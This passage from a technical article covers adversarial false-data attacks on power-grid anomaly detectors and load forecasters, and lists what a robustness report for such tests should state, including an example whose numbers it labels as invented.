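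These attacks ignored grid physics because the dataset does not describe the network. On a simulated 14-bus grid, the researchers required every altered set of readings to fit the DC equations, and so pass the residual test, but did not limit how many readings could change. A search guided by the detector's own output cut the share of false data detected to 26%. Training the detector on such attacks raised that share to 53% but lowered its clean score from 0.89 to 0.84.

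### What a robustness report should state

None of these grid defences has been tested against L0-FGSM over a range of k and ε values. A useful report on such a test would give the following details.

- The value of k, what it counts (single values or whole meters), and whether the limit applies to each round of the attack, each input window or a whole day.
- The value of ε in physical units for every kind of input, as well as on the scaled data, and whether the step uses the gradient or only its sign.
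- The inputs that could move and the rules they had to obey, such as valid ranges, the network equations and the same false value in overlapping windows.
- The attacker's access to the model, the training data and the defence, and whether the tester recomputed the attack after adding the defence.
- The attacks tried, which should include repeated gradient steps, a search that uses no gradient, and random changes of the same size for comparison.
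- The detectors that were active, with their thresholds, their false alarm rates on clean data and the share of attacks they caught.
- The model's performance without an attack, on data recorded later than the training data.

This example of a test result for a load forecaster uses invented numbers. An attacker with full access to the retrained model could change any 12 of 288 weather values per forecast, each temperature by up to 0.5 °C and each humidity reading by up to four points. The best of three attacks raised the MAPE from 2.0% to 3.1%, and random changes raised it to 2.1%. A check for sudden jumps, set to a 1% false alarm rate, flagged 6% of the altered inputs. The test did not involve bad data detection, which does not cover weather data.
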